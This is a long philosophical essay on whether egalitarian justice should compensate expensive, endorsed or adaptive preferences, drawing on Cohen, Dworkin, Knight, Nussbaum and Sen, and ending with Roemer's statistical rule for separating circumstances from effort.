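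## Whether endorsement weakens or strengthens a claim to compensation

A strict religion may teach a man that he is sinful and leave him feeling guilty for much of his life. He has less welfare than his neighbours, and if he grew up in the religion, he did not choose it, just as the Berg lover did not choose her taste. Cohen's principle, that inequalities are unjust unless they reflect people's choices, seems to give him a claim to compensation. Scanlon used this case in 1986 against the view that justice should compare people's welfare. He found it "distinctly odd" to regard the guilt as bad luck, because the man accepts it as part of a religion he believes to be true. The guilt might also lose its religious point if other people lightened it.

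### The believer who would keep his guilt

Cohen changed his principle in response to the example. He first considered saying that the believer has no claim because he chose his religion. But people usually acquire a religion the way they acquire a language, by growing up with it. The believer doesn't choose to keep it either, because he can't simply decide to stop believing teachings he is convinced are true.

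Cohen also considered saying that the believer does have a claim. The man wouldn't ask for help, because he thinks he ought to feel guilty. But people who reject his religion may think that a plainly false belief is ruining his life. Cohen suggested that if they can't persuade him, they might give him priority when they share out scarce recreational facilities. On this view, justice can require more for a person than he could sensibly ask for himself. But the argument has no force for anyone who shares the man's faith and thinks his guilt appropriate.

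Cohen eventually added the condition that others should compensate a person for a disadvantage that doesn't result from his choice only if he would also choose to be without it. The believer has no claim, because he wouldn't choose to be without his guilt. Cohen thought the condition fitted his original aim of correcting for bad luck, because a burden isn't bad luck if it is so bound up with someone's commitments that he wouldn't choose to be rid of it.

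Cohen said the change would make no real difference to policy, but he admitted that it added something new to his theory. The believer *would* choose his burden but has not chosen it, so he suffers neither because of a choice nor because of bad luck. Until then, Cohen had treated choice as the only relevant opposite of luck. On the amended view, a person's attitude to a burden can by itself defeat his claim to compensation, which is close to what Dworkin had been saying about tastes. Nonbelievers who still want to give the believer some relief would have to do so out of kindness, because Cohen can no longer say that justice requires it.

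### Loving Berg and paying for Berg

Cohen thought the amendment did not undermine the Berg lover's claim. The believer's religion requires him to feel guilt, but ticket prices have nothing to do with what makes Berg's music good. If Berg became cheaper than be-bop, the Berg lover would lose nothing she cares about. She can campaign for a public concert hall like New York's Lincoln Center without betraying her love of the music, whereas the believer couldn't ask for relief from his guilt without casting doubt on his religion.

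That is why Cohen thought it might be right to provide a concert hall even for people who had turned down free treatment for their taste.

Cohen made the same distinction among the costs of religion. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), Scanlon had imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thought the man had a weaker claim to help with the monument than he would have to help with food, even if he cared about both equally and both required the same sacrifice from other people. Cohen thought everyone should be equally able to worship, so he saw nothing very odd in a believer asking for a subsidy because his form of worship happened to be expensive. He also didn't find it strange for a poor or lame person to ask for the cost of transport to a pilgrimage. But he thought the man would have no claim if his god demanded a monument *because* it was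 expensive, since the sacrifice would then be part of what the man wanted to offer.

Ordinary purchases occasionally work the same way. Someone who drinks a certain champagne because few people can afford it would be disappointed if the price fell, so he can't complain that it is high. A stamp collector, by contrast, may love a stamp for its rarity, which may also make it expensive, but he would be delighted if other collectors lost interest and the price collapsed.

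The new condition is easy to meet because almost everyone, like the stamp collector, would choose to pay less for what they love. It rules out claims based on guilt or deliberate sacrifice, but hardly any based on price. Cohen would not have objected, since he meant to leave his disagreement with Dworkin about expensive tastes unchanged.

### Does it matter how a preference arose?

Scanlon's second challenge to Cohen concerned Rawls's suggestion that people's desires are a poor basis for claims on others because people have some control over them. Scanlon agreed that people can cultivate preferences over time, but he doubted that this explained why others needn't pay for expensive ones. If it did, a man who deliberately took up an interest should have a weaker claim to help with it than a man who acquired the same interest through chance encounters. Scanlon thought their claims were equally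 strong. He allowed only that the interest's origin might matter if its owner came to see it as a crippling obsession and wanted help to get rid of it.

On Scanlon's account, choice matters only as evidence of how central an interest is to human life. If people can choose to develop an interest, then a person who has it might never have had it. The interest is therefore peripheral, however much it means to that person, and peripheral interests don't give people urgent claims. A lover of Berg's operas has a weak claim because a normal life can do without opera, and her claim would be just as weak if she had been born with the taste.

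Cohen thought the origins of an interest do matter, because someone who takes it up knowing what it will cost has less to complain about than someone who acquires it by accident. He also questioned whether people can have urgent claims only on the basis of interests that everyone shares. Religion seems to be a counterexample, since many people have no interest in it, yet believers have an urgent claim that others not interfere with their worship. Scanlon had anticipated this and suggested that "religion or something like it" has a central place in anyone's life. Cohen replied that if "something like it" means only that everyone has something that matters a great deal to them, Scanlon is relying on people's own rankings of their interests, which Scanlon wanted to avoid. If it means something more specific, Cohen couldn't see what every normal life contains that is relevantly like religion.

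Cohen has the stronger argument in this exchange about religion, but it doesn't refute Scanlon's comparison between food and the monument. One can think both that the origin of a preference matters and that hunger matters more than monuments. Cohen agreed that we can't measure advantages simply by asking people how much they care, and that someone has to judge how large each advantage is. The Berg lover may therefore have a genuine but weak claim to compensation.

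### Steve, Harry and the price of steak

Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, uses a case to separate the facts that might matter. Steve and Harry have £10 each, and a steak costs £10 and a hamburger £2. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, and Harry the reverse. Steve does best by buying one steak, which gives him 10 units, while Harry buys five hamburgers and gets 50. Neither can now change his taste.

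Equality of welfare would require Harry to give Steve some of his money, just as it would require the be-bop lover to help pay for the Berg lover's tickets. Scanlon would presumably first point out that Steve can afford five hamburgers and needn't go hungry.

The price of steak alone doesn't make Steve's taste expensive in the relevant sense. In *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, Kaplow (2006) compares a $10 good with a $5 one. If the $10 good gives its buyer twice the benefit, he is as well off as someone who prefers the $5 good, and the question of compensation doesn't arise.

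Now suppose Steve once liked hamburgers as much as Harry does but deliberately taught himself to prefer steak. At that time a steak and a hamburger each cost £2, so his £10 would have bought five steaks and given him 50 units. The price of steak then rose fivefold, which he couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Steve therefore chose his taste without choosing for it to be expensive.

Dworkin distinguishes preference luck, which is luck in having the preferences one has, from price luck, which is luck in what they cost. In 1989 Cohen wrote that he distinguished among expensive tastes according to whether people could reasonably be held responsible for *them*, which sounds like a view about preference luck. If having chosen a taste were enough to rule out compensation, Steve would have no claim. In *Expensive Taste Rides Again*, his contribution to *Dworkin and His Critics* (2004), Cohen corrected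 his sentence to say that what matters is whether people are responsible for the fact that their tastes are expensive. Steve isn't, so Cohen would compensate him. If Steve had known that prices were likely to rise and gambled that they wouldn't, he would be responsible for the expense.

Dworkin holds that bad price luck gives Steve no more of a complaint than the castaway whose land becomes more expensive when someone else starts bidding for it. Kaplow notes that popularity can make a taste either more or less expensive. Steve may be suffering because too many people share his taste, whereas the Berg lover suffers because too few share hers.

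Price luck is also hard to separate from preference luck. The price of steak rose for both men, but the rise harmed only Steve, because he loves steak. Cohen can separate the two by asking what Steve would change. If Steve would keep his love of steak and bring back the old price, then his complaint is about the price. That is a reasonable account of his complaint, but it doesn't show that the complaint is justified, since Harry would also like hamburgers to be cheaper.

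### Cohen turns Dworkin's reason around

The correction about prices only clarified Cohen's view, but the 2004 essay also changed his position on people who do choose expensive tastes, knowing what they will cost. In 1989 he had argued against compensating them. He now distinguished judgmental tastes, which are informed by a judgment that their object is valuable, from brute tastes, which embody no such judgment. The Berg lover's taste is judgmental because she thinks the music is marvellous. Cohen's example of a brute taste was his own liking for Diet Coke, a liking he didn't particularly approve of.

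A person may endorse a brute taste. A man who likes Diet Coke may refuse a pill that would stop him liking it, yet see no merit in the drink beyond the fact that he likes it. Cohen's distinction therefore depends on whether a person values the object of his taste, not just on whether he is content to have that taste.

Cohen no longer thought people should have to pay for an expensive judgmental taste merely because they chose to develop it or could now get rid of it. People identify with such tastes, he argued, so others can't reasonably expect them to have avoided developing these tastes or to give them up. In a passage that Knight quotes, Cohen says he sees Dworkin's reason for withholding compensation as a reason for offering it. In his view, asking people to forgo what they value because it is expensive means asking them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them".

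Suppose Steve cultivated his taste when steak already cost £10, because he thought learning to appreciate good meat would improve his life. In 1989 Cohen would have told him to pay for it himself. On Knight's reading of the later essay, Steve has a claim to compensation even though he is responsible for having an expensive taste. The table shows how the three positions apply to different versions of Steve, assuming he can't now change his taste.

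| Steve's history and present attitude | Dworkin | Cohen in 1989 | Cohen in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He didn't choose the taste and wishes he had Harry's | Claim | Claim | Claim |
| He didn't choose the taste and is glad to have it | No claim | Claim | Claim |
| He chose it when steak was cheap, couldn't foresee the price rise, and is glad to have it | No claim | Claim | Claim |
| He chose it knowing the price, because he thought steak worth appreciating, and is glad to have it | No claim | No claim | Claim |
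| He chose it knowing the price, without thinking steak especially valuable, and is glad to have it | No claim | No claim | No claim |

Knight adds that Steve's earlier attitude must matter as well as his present one. If Steve took up steak with no particular regard for it and came to value it only years later, it may now be unreasonable to expect him to give the taste up. But it would still have been reasonable to expect him not to acquire it, because he could have declined at the time without going against anything he valued. Knight concludes that Cohen has no reason to excuse this Steve from paying.

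One objection to Cohen's new argument is that Steve can go on valuing steak even if the government refuses to subsidise it. He just has to decide how much of his own money to spend on it. Cohen says that people shouldn't have to forgo *or restrict* the satisfaction of preferences they identify with, but everyone has to restrict something they value, because nobody can afford everything. The Berg lover who hears *Wozzeck* once a year may be disappointed, but she isn't alienated from anything. Cohen's argument is more convincing when a preference is so expensive that its holder can't satisfy it at all, since someone who can never practise what he most values may well have to become a different sort of person to be content.

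### Can someone choose a taste without valuing anything?

On Cohen's new view, people who choose expensive brute tastes still have to pay for them. Knight doubts that many such people exist. He considers how a man called Jerry might have come to like Diet Coke. If Jerry's parents brought him up on it, a hypnotist implanted the taste, or a bartender served him one by mistake and he was hooked, then he didn't choose the taste. If he deliberately set out to like it, he must have seen some value in doing so, however silly, or his behaviour would make no sense. The taste would then be judgmental rather than brute.

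Perhaps Jerry had no opinion of Diet Coke, tried one out of curiosity, and found that he wanted more. His taste is brute, and he arguably chose it, since he chose the first sip. But he could have avoided it only by acting against his judgment that the drink was worth trying. Cohen thinks it unreasonable to expect people to act against their judgments about what to like, and Knight sees no reason to treat judgments about what to try differently.

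The same goes for a Jerry who makes all his decisions by rolling dice and orders a Diet Coke because its number comes up. He has no view about the drink, but he believes in living by the dice. A purely impulsive Jerry may have no relevant judgment at all. Knight thinks it would be at least as unreasonable to make him pay, because he would have had to act against a temperament he had never thought to question.

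Knight concludes that Cohen must choose between two rules. If a taste is judgmental only when its holder valued the object of the taste, Cohen treats curious Jerry differently from Steve for no good moral reason. If any taste that results from acting on a value judgment counts, he has to compensate people for nearly every expensive taste, which is very close to equality of welfare. This would include even someone who could get rid of a taste without effort or sacrifice but refuses, since refusing presumably reflects a value judgment too.

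Cohen could reply that he was concerned with what is *deep* in people. Jerry would have lost almost nothing by leaving his curiosity unsatisfied, whereas someone who has organised her life around music would lose a great deal by giving it up. The reply is sensible, but it makes the strength of an attachment matter more than whether it includes a judgment. A brute taste can be deeper than a taste that includes a judgment. For example, a man may care more about the dish his grandmother cooked every Sunday, which he admits is nothing special, than about modern dance, which he thinks is important.

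Knight recognises that value judgments vary in strength. One person who gave up cultivating a taste for the theatre might suffer great anguish, and another might hardly notice. He suggests that Cohen should have kept his 1989 principle and accepted that strong value judgments may reduce a person's responsibility for choosing an expensive taste. How much they reduce it would depend on where the judgment came from, what the person knew about the costs, how other people with similar judgments and information behave, and which account of free will is correct. Knight isn't convinced that justice requires this sort of compensation.

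Attributive and consequential responsibility can differ here too. Someone can be less responsible for the consequences of a choice because it reflects her values, even though on Watson's account those values are what make the choice most fully her own. A bank clerk who hands over the money at gunpoint acts on an excellent judgment, and nobody expects her to repay the bank. Her judgment excuses her because the alternative was terrible. Steve's alternative to learning to love steak was to go on eating hamburgers, which he used to enjoy, so his judgment gives him much less of an excuse.

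The argument about chosen tastes would matter less if people had no reason to choose expensive ones. Kaplow points out that choosing an expensive taste seems irrational, because it leaves a person with less satisfaction from the same money. Full compensation would at best make up the loss, and partial compensation would leave the person worse off than before, so subsidies wouldn't give anyone a reason to cultivate expensive tastes. At most, people might take less care to avoid acquiring them by accident, as insured people sometimes take less care of their property.

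This helps answer the worry that people would exploit a generous scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme would be fair. People who cultivate such tastes usually aren't trying to get more satisfaction for their money. Dworkin says Louis, who schooled himself to need ancient claret, was trying to make his life better in some way. His taste therefore seems judgmental, and Cohen's later view seems to give him the claim that Cohen had denied him in 1989. Dworkin thought Louis's claim was, if anything, less appealing than that of someone who tries an expensive experience on a whim and gets hooked, because Louis acted so deliberately in his own interests. Knight thinks Cohen's emphasis on Louis valuing claret won't change the mind of anyone who shares this reaction.

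### Does Cohen's view become equality of welfare?

Dworkin had made a similar charge against Cohen's original view. In *Sovereign Virtue* he called it equality of welfare "under a different name", and he returned to the point in his 2004 replies. The charge relies on his argument that every chosen taste, like Louis's taste for claret, comes from something unchosen. If people have a claim to compensation whenever their tastes are ultimately unchosen, they have a claim for all their expensive tastes, so Cohen's appeal to choice does not exclude anyone from compensation.

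Cohen answered that a difference of principle would remain even if every expensive taste turned out to be unchosen. Similarly, if nobody were ever at fault, a fund that pays everyone who is injured would make the same payments as a fund that pays only injured people who were not at fault. But the reasons for the payments would differ, and only the second fund would refuse a careless claimant if there were one. Cohen is right, but he had offered choice as the reason egalitarians needn't pay for Louis's claret. If the charge succeeds, his view requires them to pay for it after all.

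Dworkin argued that Cohen's view commits him to compensating people for all their expensive tastes, because none of them are really chosen. Knight grants that some are chosen, but argues that Cohen's position after 2004 commits him to compensating people for those too, because they reflect value judgments. Showing that people really do choose some of their expensive tastes would therefore answer Dworkin's objection but not Knight's.

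Holtug (2015), in *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes*, defends the view that people shouldn't have less welfare than others through bad luck. Holtug reads Dworkin as objecting that this view either collapses into ordinary equality of welfare or relies on an account of luck that is incoherent or at least can't justify redistribution. Holtug argues that Dworkin has established neither. If Holtug is right, a welfare egalitarian can consistently refuse Louis's request on the grounds that he chose his taste. But this helps Cohen's 1989 position more than his 2004 one, because by 2004 Cohen no longer treated choice as a sufficient reason to refuse.

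One could resist the collapse by arguing that a choice can matter even if its causes were unchosen, because the person had an alternative. Steve could have gone on eating hamburgers, whatever made him want to appreciate good food. The six-year-old who fell in love with Berg had no comparable chance to decline. Dworkin can't simply reject this idea, because he also lets people's choices affect what they end up with. He expects a gambler to bear his losses even though the gambler didn't choose his appetite for risk. But Dworkin can explain this more easily than Cohen can, because Dworkin never claimed that people must have chosen their attitudes before they can be expected to bear the costs.

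Even a perfect account of choice wouldn't have persuaded Dworkin. Clayton distinguishes two objections in Cohen's critique. The first is that Dworkin wrongly leaves welfare out when comparing people, and the second is that he ignores whether they are responsible for their disadvantages. Questions about how Steve came by his taste belong to the second, and they arise only if we already think it matters that he gets 10 units and Harry gets 50. Dye observes in *Dworkin and His Critics*, a 2006 review of the volume containing the exchange, that Dworkin remained unconvinced because he rejected the idea that welfare can measure equality or justice at all. Dye found Cohen's argument impressive but perhaps not wholly successful.

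### Whether people must think themselves worse off

Later defenders of Dworkin have focused on his continuity test, which lets people make political claims only about what they treat as a disadvantage in their own lives. On one version of the test, a person can demand compensation from someone else only if she thinks she is worse off than that person, all things considered. The guilty believer fails this test even without Cohen's amendment, because he thinks he is better off being devout, even with the guilt, than he would be if he were cheerful but mistaken. The Berg lover also fails it if she prefers her own life, with a few evenings of Berg, to her neighbour's, with be-bop every night.

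Cohen thinks this comparison misses her complaint, which is about the price of her tickets. Dworkin's defenders can answer that equality concerns how people stand in relation to one another, and that nearly everybody would be better off if prices suited them better. But Cohen is also comparing people. The neighbour can hear the music he loves as often as he likes and she can't hear hers, whether or not she would trade places with him.

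One defence of the continuity test relies on Dworkin's distinction between integrated and detached values. Roughly, a value is detached if we can work out what it requires without considering our other values, and integrated if we can't. If equality is an integrated value, we should choose a measure of it partly for its effects on related ideals. One such ideal is a community whose members can justify their claims to one another. Louis would undermine such a community if he told his neighbours that his love of claret was a handicap they should pay for, while privately thinking that it made his life better than theirs. The test would rule out such claims.

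Someone who regards equality as a detached value will not accept this argument. Suppose two people live on separate islands and don't know of each other, and one has far more than the other through luck alone. A critic may think this unjust even though the islanders share no community and make no claims on each other. If the critic is right, the test may describe how citizens should talk to one another but not what equality is. Defenders of the test deny that equality is detached, but anyone who objects to the inequality between the islands has some reason to disagree with them.

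Even if equality is an integrated value, the defence works better against Louis than against the Berg lover. She says that she loves Berg's music and wishes it cost less, not that her taste is a handicap. She tells her friends and her neighbours the same thing, so she isn't being insincere. To exclude her, the test must require that she think herself worse off *all things considered*, and it is less clear why an honest community would need that. A deaf man may be glad to be deaf, refuse a cure, and think his life better than most hearing people's. He can still ask a hospital for an interpreter without contradicting his beliefs about his own life. Dworkin's defenders could say that he is asking for equal access to a public service, not for compensation, but they would then have to explain why the Berg lover can't ask for a subsidised concert hall on the same grounds.

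## Endorsed preferences formed under hardship

Some people want unusually little because they have never had much. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They were severely malnourished and their village had no reliable clean water. Yet until a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished, because they knew no other way to live. Unlike the Berg lover, who has the same income as her neighbour and would like extra help, these women asked for nothing even though they had far less than an equal share.

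If we measured welfare by how satisfied people are, equality of welfare could require the villagers to pay towards the Berg lover's tickets, which hardly any egalitarian would accept. But Dworkin treats the Berg lover's attitude to her taste as a reason not to compensate her, so he has to explain why the villagers' contentment isn't a reason to leave them as they are.

### The fox and the grapes

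In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a nearly starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are too green. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) uses the fox to argue against the utilitarian idea that justice consists in satisfying people's wants. On this view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by citing his preferences. Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when people have adjusted them in this way to what is possible for them.

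On Nussbaum's reading of Elster, people form adaptive preferences through a process they neither control nor notice, which excludes deliberately training oneself to want less. Suppose a student spends a year eating plain food and buying no clothes because she wants to stop caring about money. She may end up with the same wants as someone who has got used to being poor, but she decided to change and knows why. Elster also excludes preferences that change because people learn something. A man who learns from living in both the city and the country that he prefers the country will probably still prefer it if he has to move back to the city. If his preference were adaptive, he would come to prefer whichever place he lived in.

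*Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation makes people less autonomous, but gives a different reason. Adaptation works by covert influence, so the person can't be aware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour once he realised he believed it only because they were out of reach. The student, by contrast, can keep her modest tastes while knowing exactly how she acquired them.

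People may also discover that their modest wants came from hardship and decide to keep them. Nussbaum retells a letter to an American advice column that the philosopher Richard Brandt discussed in 1979. The writer's husband had grown up fatherless in the Depression and was now wealthy, but he saved so obsessively for his old age that he bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread. Brandt thought such a desire would weaken once the man understood its roots in early deprivation. He called a desire irrational if it couldn't survive repeated reflection on the facts. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call the desire exaggerated without some view of how much people ought to care about money, and the facts alone don't provide that view. If the husband understood his history and still refused a free cure, he would endorse his thrift as fully as the Berg lover endorses her taste.

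Nussbaum also thinks Elster condemns too much. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, short people usually stop dreaming of basketball stardom, and Nussbaum herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. They all adjust to what is possible without planning to, and they are often better off for it. Feudalism likewise kept people from aspiring to political equality, which is much more troubling, although the psychological process may be the same. Nussbaum concludes that such adjustment is a problem only when people stop wanting something they have a right to. This is persuasive, but it limits what we can prove by calling a preference adaptive. We can't use the villagers' low expectations to show that someone owed them clean water, because we have to establish that before we can say anything was wrong with their expectations.

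### Satisfied widows and dissatisfied villagers

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used adaptation mainly as an argument against measuring wellbeing by satisfaction. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. According to Nussbaum, 45.6 per cent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of health care and food. The survey recorded only what people said, so the argument depends on other evidence that widows were in worse health. We also can't tell from the survey whether the widows felt well or merely thought it improper to complain. In either case, an official who relied on their answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

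People adjust to privilege too. Nussbaum points out that people used to being pampered become unusually discontented when the pampering stops. If we judged who needed help by how satisfied they were, a man who missed his servants might have a stronger claim than a widow who had never had enough to eat.

In Andhra Pradesh, the government programme made the villagers less satisfied. They began asking the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked them about the biggest change, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now. She reports that they wouldn't choose to go back. They may have said what they thought a visitor wanted to hear, but they were also pressing officials for more of the same. If we looked only at their discontent, we would conclude that the programme had harmed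 them. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that many writers cite adaptation as a reason to reject happiness as an account of wellbeing.

Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Cohen uses food to explain the appeal of this approach. We could ask how much food a person has, how well nourished she is, or how much she thinks she gets out of eating. Sen saw that nourishment matters separately from the other two, because the same rations nourish people differently and a hungry person may have learned not to mind. Cohen agreed but thought "capability" a poor name for it, because being well nourished is good for a person apart from anything it enables her to do.

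### An equal share for people who would settle for less

Dworkin counts a modest taste as belonging to the person, just as he does an expensive one. But he defines equality of resources by the size of people's shares, and neither kind of taste changes the size of a person's share. This rule denies the Berg lover a subsidy, and it also protects people who ask for little. Suppose one of Dworkin's castaways grew up in poverty and would be content with 40 shells' worth of land. She still gets 100 shells. She can spend the other 60 on something else or give them away, and nobody can demand them on the ground that she doesn't need them.

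This explains why he can treat the Berg lover and the villagers differently. She already has an equal share, and under his continuity test she can't claim more for a taste she is glad to have. The villagers never had an equal share, so they can claim one without regretting any of their preferences.

Other parts of Dworkin's theory protect them less well. A woman who has learned to be content with very little might not want anyone else's bundle, so a very unequal distribution could pass the envy test. Dworkin can answer that everyone must also have started with equal bidding power. Compensation for illness and disability is a harder problem, because it depends on what insurance the average person would have bought. If hardship has taught most people in a society to put up with poor health, they may think little insurance is worth buying, so the payments would be small. The legal theorist Cass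 Sunstein, whom Nussbaum discusses, argues more generally that we can't justify institutions simply by citing people's preferences, because laws and institutions help to shape those preferences.

Cohen asks whether people have access to advantages. The villagers had no access to clean water and had not chosen to go without it, so they have a claim to compensation. Their contentment doesn't cancel that claim, just as Tiny Tim's happiness doesn't cancel his claim to a wheelchair. Cohen agrees with Sen that a person shouldn't lose such a claim because he has learned to bear his hardship bravely.

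This is less secure under the condition Cohen added to deal with the guilty believer, which restricts compensation to disadvantages that people would choose to be without. Suppose a wife goes hungry because she believes a good wife should eat last. If she would be glad to have enough food for everyone, she values eating last but not going hungry, just as the Berg lover values the music but not the price of the tickets, so she keeps her claim. But if she thinks that going hungry is itself part of being a good wife, she resembles the believer and loses it. This is hard to accept, since she may have learned the belief from people who benefit from it. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that men wanted women to be willing slaves rather than forced ones, and used education to make them so. Cohen's condition would have weakened women's claims to the extent that this education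 succeeded.

Cohen could reply that justice gives the wife access to food, and that she may decide whether to eat it. This reply is reasonable if no one would punish her for eating, but it doesn't address how she came to think she shouldn't.

### What Jude should get

The case of Jude shows how far the theories differ about modest tastes. Jude needed £50 a week until he acquired a taste for bullfights, which raised his needs to £70, still less than the £100 most people need.

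Equal opportunity for welfare keeps him on £50. He could have had average welfare on that income, and Cohen assumes he could have suppressed his desire to cultivate the new taste without much difficulty, so his shortfall reflects his own choice. Equality of resources gives him £100 regardless of his tastes or where they came from.

Under equal access to advantage, Jude gets at least £70 and probably less than £100. On £70 he has fewer resources than other people and only the same welfare, so Cohen sees no reason to say he has too much. But Cohen would allow some deduction from the normal income because Jude is fortunate in being able to get welfare out of money. Cohen was uncomfortable with this answer because it relies on his untidy mixture of resources and welfare, which is also why his theory gives only a range.

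The example doesn't explain why Jude's wants were modest to begin with. Suppose he grew up poor and never imagined that foreign travel was for people like him until a novel gave him the idea. Under equal opportunity for welfare, his new wish would still count as an expensive taste he chose to develop, and he would still be kept on £50. By the same reasoning, any villagers who chose to take part in the government programme and wanted more afterwards would have no claim to compensation for their discontent. Arneson's later, objective conception of welfare helps avoid this conclusion, because on that view dirty water can lower a person's welfare whether or not she minds it.

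Cohen's theory has a milder form of the same problem. If poverty taught Jude to get a lot out of a little, the deduction penalizes him for an ability he acquired by going without, and it seems wrong to call that ability fortunate. Dworkin avoids this problem because he never asks how much welfare Jude gets from his money. This is an advantage of equal shares, even for someone who thinks Dworkin is too hard on the Berg lover.

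### When people say they are content

Endorsement is weak evidence that a preference arose fairly. A wife who eats last may be as devoted to her duties as a music lover is to Berg, and may have thought about them just as carefully. We have to find out separately whether she ever had decent alternatives, because we can't infer that from her present attitude.

It can also be hard to tell whether people endorse their situation. Nussbaum notes that women living under oppression often say one thing in front of their oppressors and another to people they trust. Others are resigned. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay, and who didn't complain because she thought this would never change. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She always thought the abuse was bad but saw it as part of a woman's lot. Nothing in Nussbaum's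 account suggests that Jayamma would have turned down fair pay or that Vasanti wanted to be abused, so neither woman endorsed what she put up with.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against concluding that deprived people can't judge for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the best food may be making a sensible bargain among bad options if he controls the money and could throw her out. An aid worker who mistook this for low self-esteem might offer her counselling when she needed her own income. Khader still thinks we should question preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. But she wants outsiders to do this with the person concerned, who usually knows more about her situation than they do.

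Even a preference that someone wouldn't have formed in better conditions may deserve some respect. Scanlon argued that desires matter in judging how well a life is going only because satisfying them is pleasant or because they point to things that are good anyway. Nussbaum thinks this overlooks that people are "active and striving beings", and that their reaching out for something matters in itself. She thinks this gives governments a reason to hesitate, though it doesn't settle what they should do. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few writers are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences altogether.

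Governments can often make up a shortage without overriding anyone's preferences. They can pipe clean water to a village and let the villagers decide whether to drink it, or pay the thrifty husband his pension without making him buy new clothes. Dworkin's equal shares and Cohen's equal access both allow this, as does Nussbaum, who wants governments to secure people's capabilities and leave them free not to use them. The approach fails when there is money for only one project and the villagers want something that officials think they need less. If the villagers ask for a shrine and the government builds a clinic, they may live longer but can still reasonably complain that nobody listened to them. Building the shrine, however, would leave children without a doctor when they are too young to have endorsed anything.

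## Rules for compensating circumstances but not preferences

Officials who have to divide a health budget among millions of patients can't ask each of them how she acquired her habits and whether she would give them up. Economists have tried to turn the dispute between Dworkin and Cohen into rules that such officials could apply. Each rule divides whatever affects a person's outcome into things she should answer for and things she shouldn't, and then determines who should get how much. Economists usually call the things she shouldn't answer for "circumstances" and often call the rest "effort", even when the rest includes tastes that take no effort.

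### Comparing people with others of their type

The economist John Roemer illustrated his rule in a Boston Review essay with the question of who should pay when smokers get lung cancer. People smoke partly because of their class, upbringing and education and partly by choice, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed in any one person. Roemer separates them statistically. Society first agrees on a list of circumstances that influence smoking and people can't control. Officials then sort people into types whose members have roughly the same circumstances. If the list is age, ethnicity, gender and occupation, sixty-year-old white female college professors are one type and sixty-year-old black male steelworkers are another.

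Suppose the median professor smoked for 8 years and the median steelworker for 30. Roemer compares each smoker with others of the same type, because no steelworker is responsible for belonging to a type whose members smoke so much. Each median smoker smoked for longer than half of their type, so he concludes that the two behaved equally responsibly. If society pays the whole cost of treating the median professor's cancer, it should do the same for the median steelworker. Likewise, it should treat a professor at the 80th percentile of her type as it treats a steelworker at the 80th percentile of his. Within each type, people who smoked less get better terms. A professor who smoked for 30 years would therefore have to pay more than the median steelworker, who smoked for just as long.

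Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, states the idea more abstractly. Suppose effort ranges from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one, with people spread evenly over each range. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but exceeds that of only a quarter of the advantaged type. Roemer measures how hard a person tried by her percentile within her type, because the range of effort is a fact about the type.

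It is usually impossible to make the types equal at every percentile at once. A treatment that closes the gap between median smokers, for example, may leave a gap between the heaviest ones. Roemer's usual compromise is to look at each percentile, find the type that does worst there, and choose the policy that makes the average of these worst outcomes as high as possible. In symbols, he chooses the policy φ that maximises

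∫₀¹ minₜ vᵗ(π, φ) dπ,

where vᵗ(π, φ) is the outcome under φ of people in type t at percentile π, with π running from 0 to 1.

Here is a simplified version with invented life expectancies. The two types are the same size, and in each, half the people are careful and half are careless.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professors | 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Careful steelworkers | 70 | 74 | 70 |
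| Careless professors | 70 | 67 | 66 |
| Careless steelworkers | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Average of all four | 70 | 69.75 | 68 |
| Lowest of all four | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Roemer's score | 65 | 68 | 67 |

Under policy A, the worse-off careful people live to 70 and the worse-off careless people to 60, so Roemer's score is the average, 65. Under B, they live to 74 and 62, which gives a score of 68. Roemer's rule selects B because its score is higher than A's or C's. A utilitarian who wanted the highest average lifespan would choose A, and someone who cared only about the worst-off would choose C. Roemer notes that his rule usually falls between the other two. Among later adaptations, *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies the rule to predictions made by machine learning.

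### Who draws up the list?

One objection is that what people are held responsible for depends entirely on the list of circumstances. If the list is empty, everyone belongs to one type, and the steelworker is responsible for all 30 years. If it is so long that no two people share the same circumstances, each person is the only member of their type. No differences between people can then be attributed to effort, so the rule requires equal outcomes.

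In the Boston Review essay, Roemer mentions the discovery that cigarette manufacturers knew nicotine was addictive and that many or all added more of it. If doctors could measure how prone each person is to addiction, he thinks this should go on the list too, and it might explain much of the variation within types. A heavy smoker might then gain a claim to free treatment because someone had invented a test, although nothing about him had changed.

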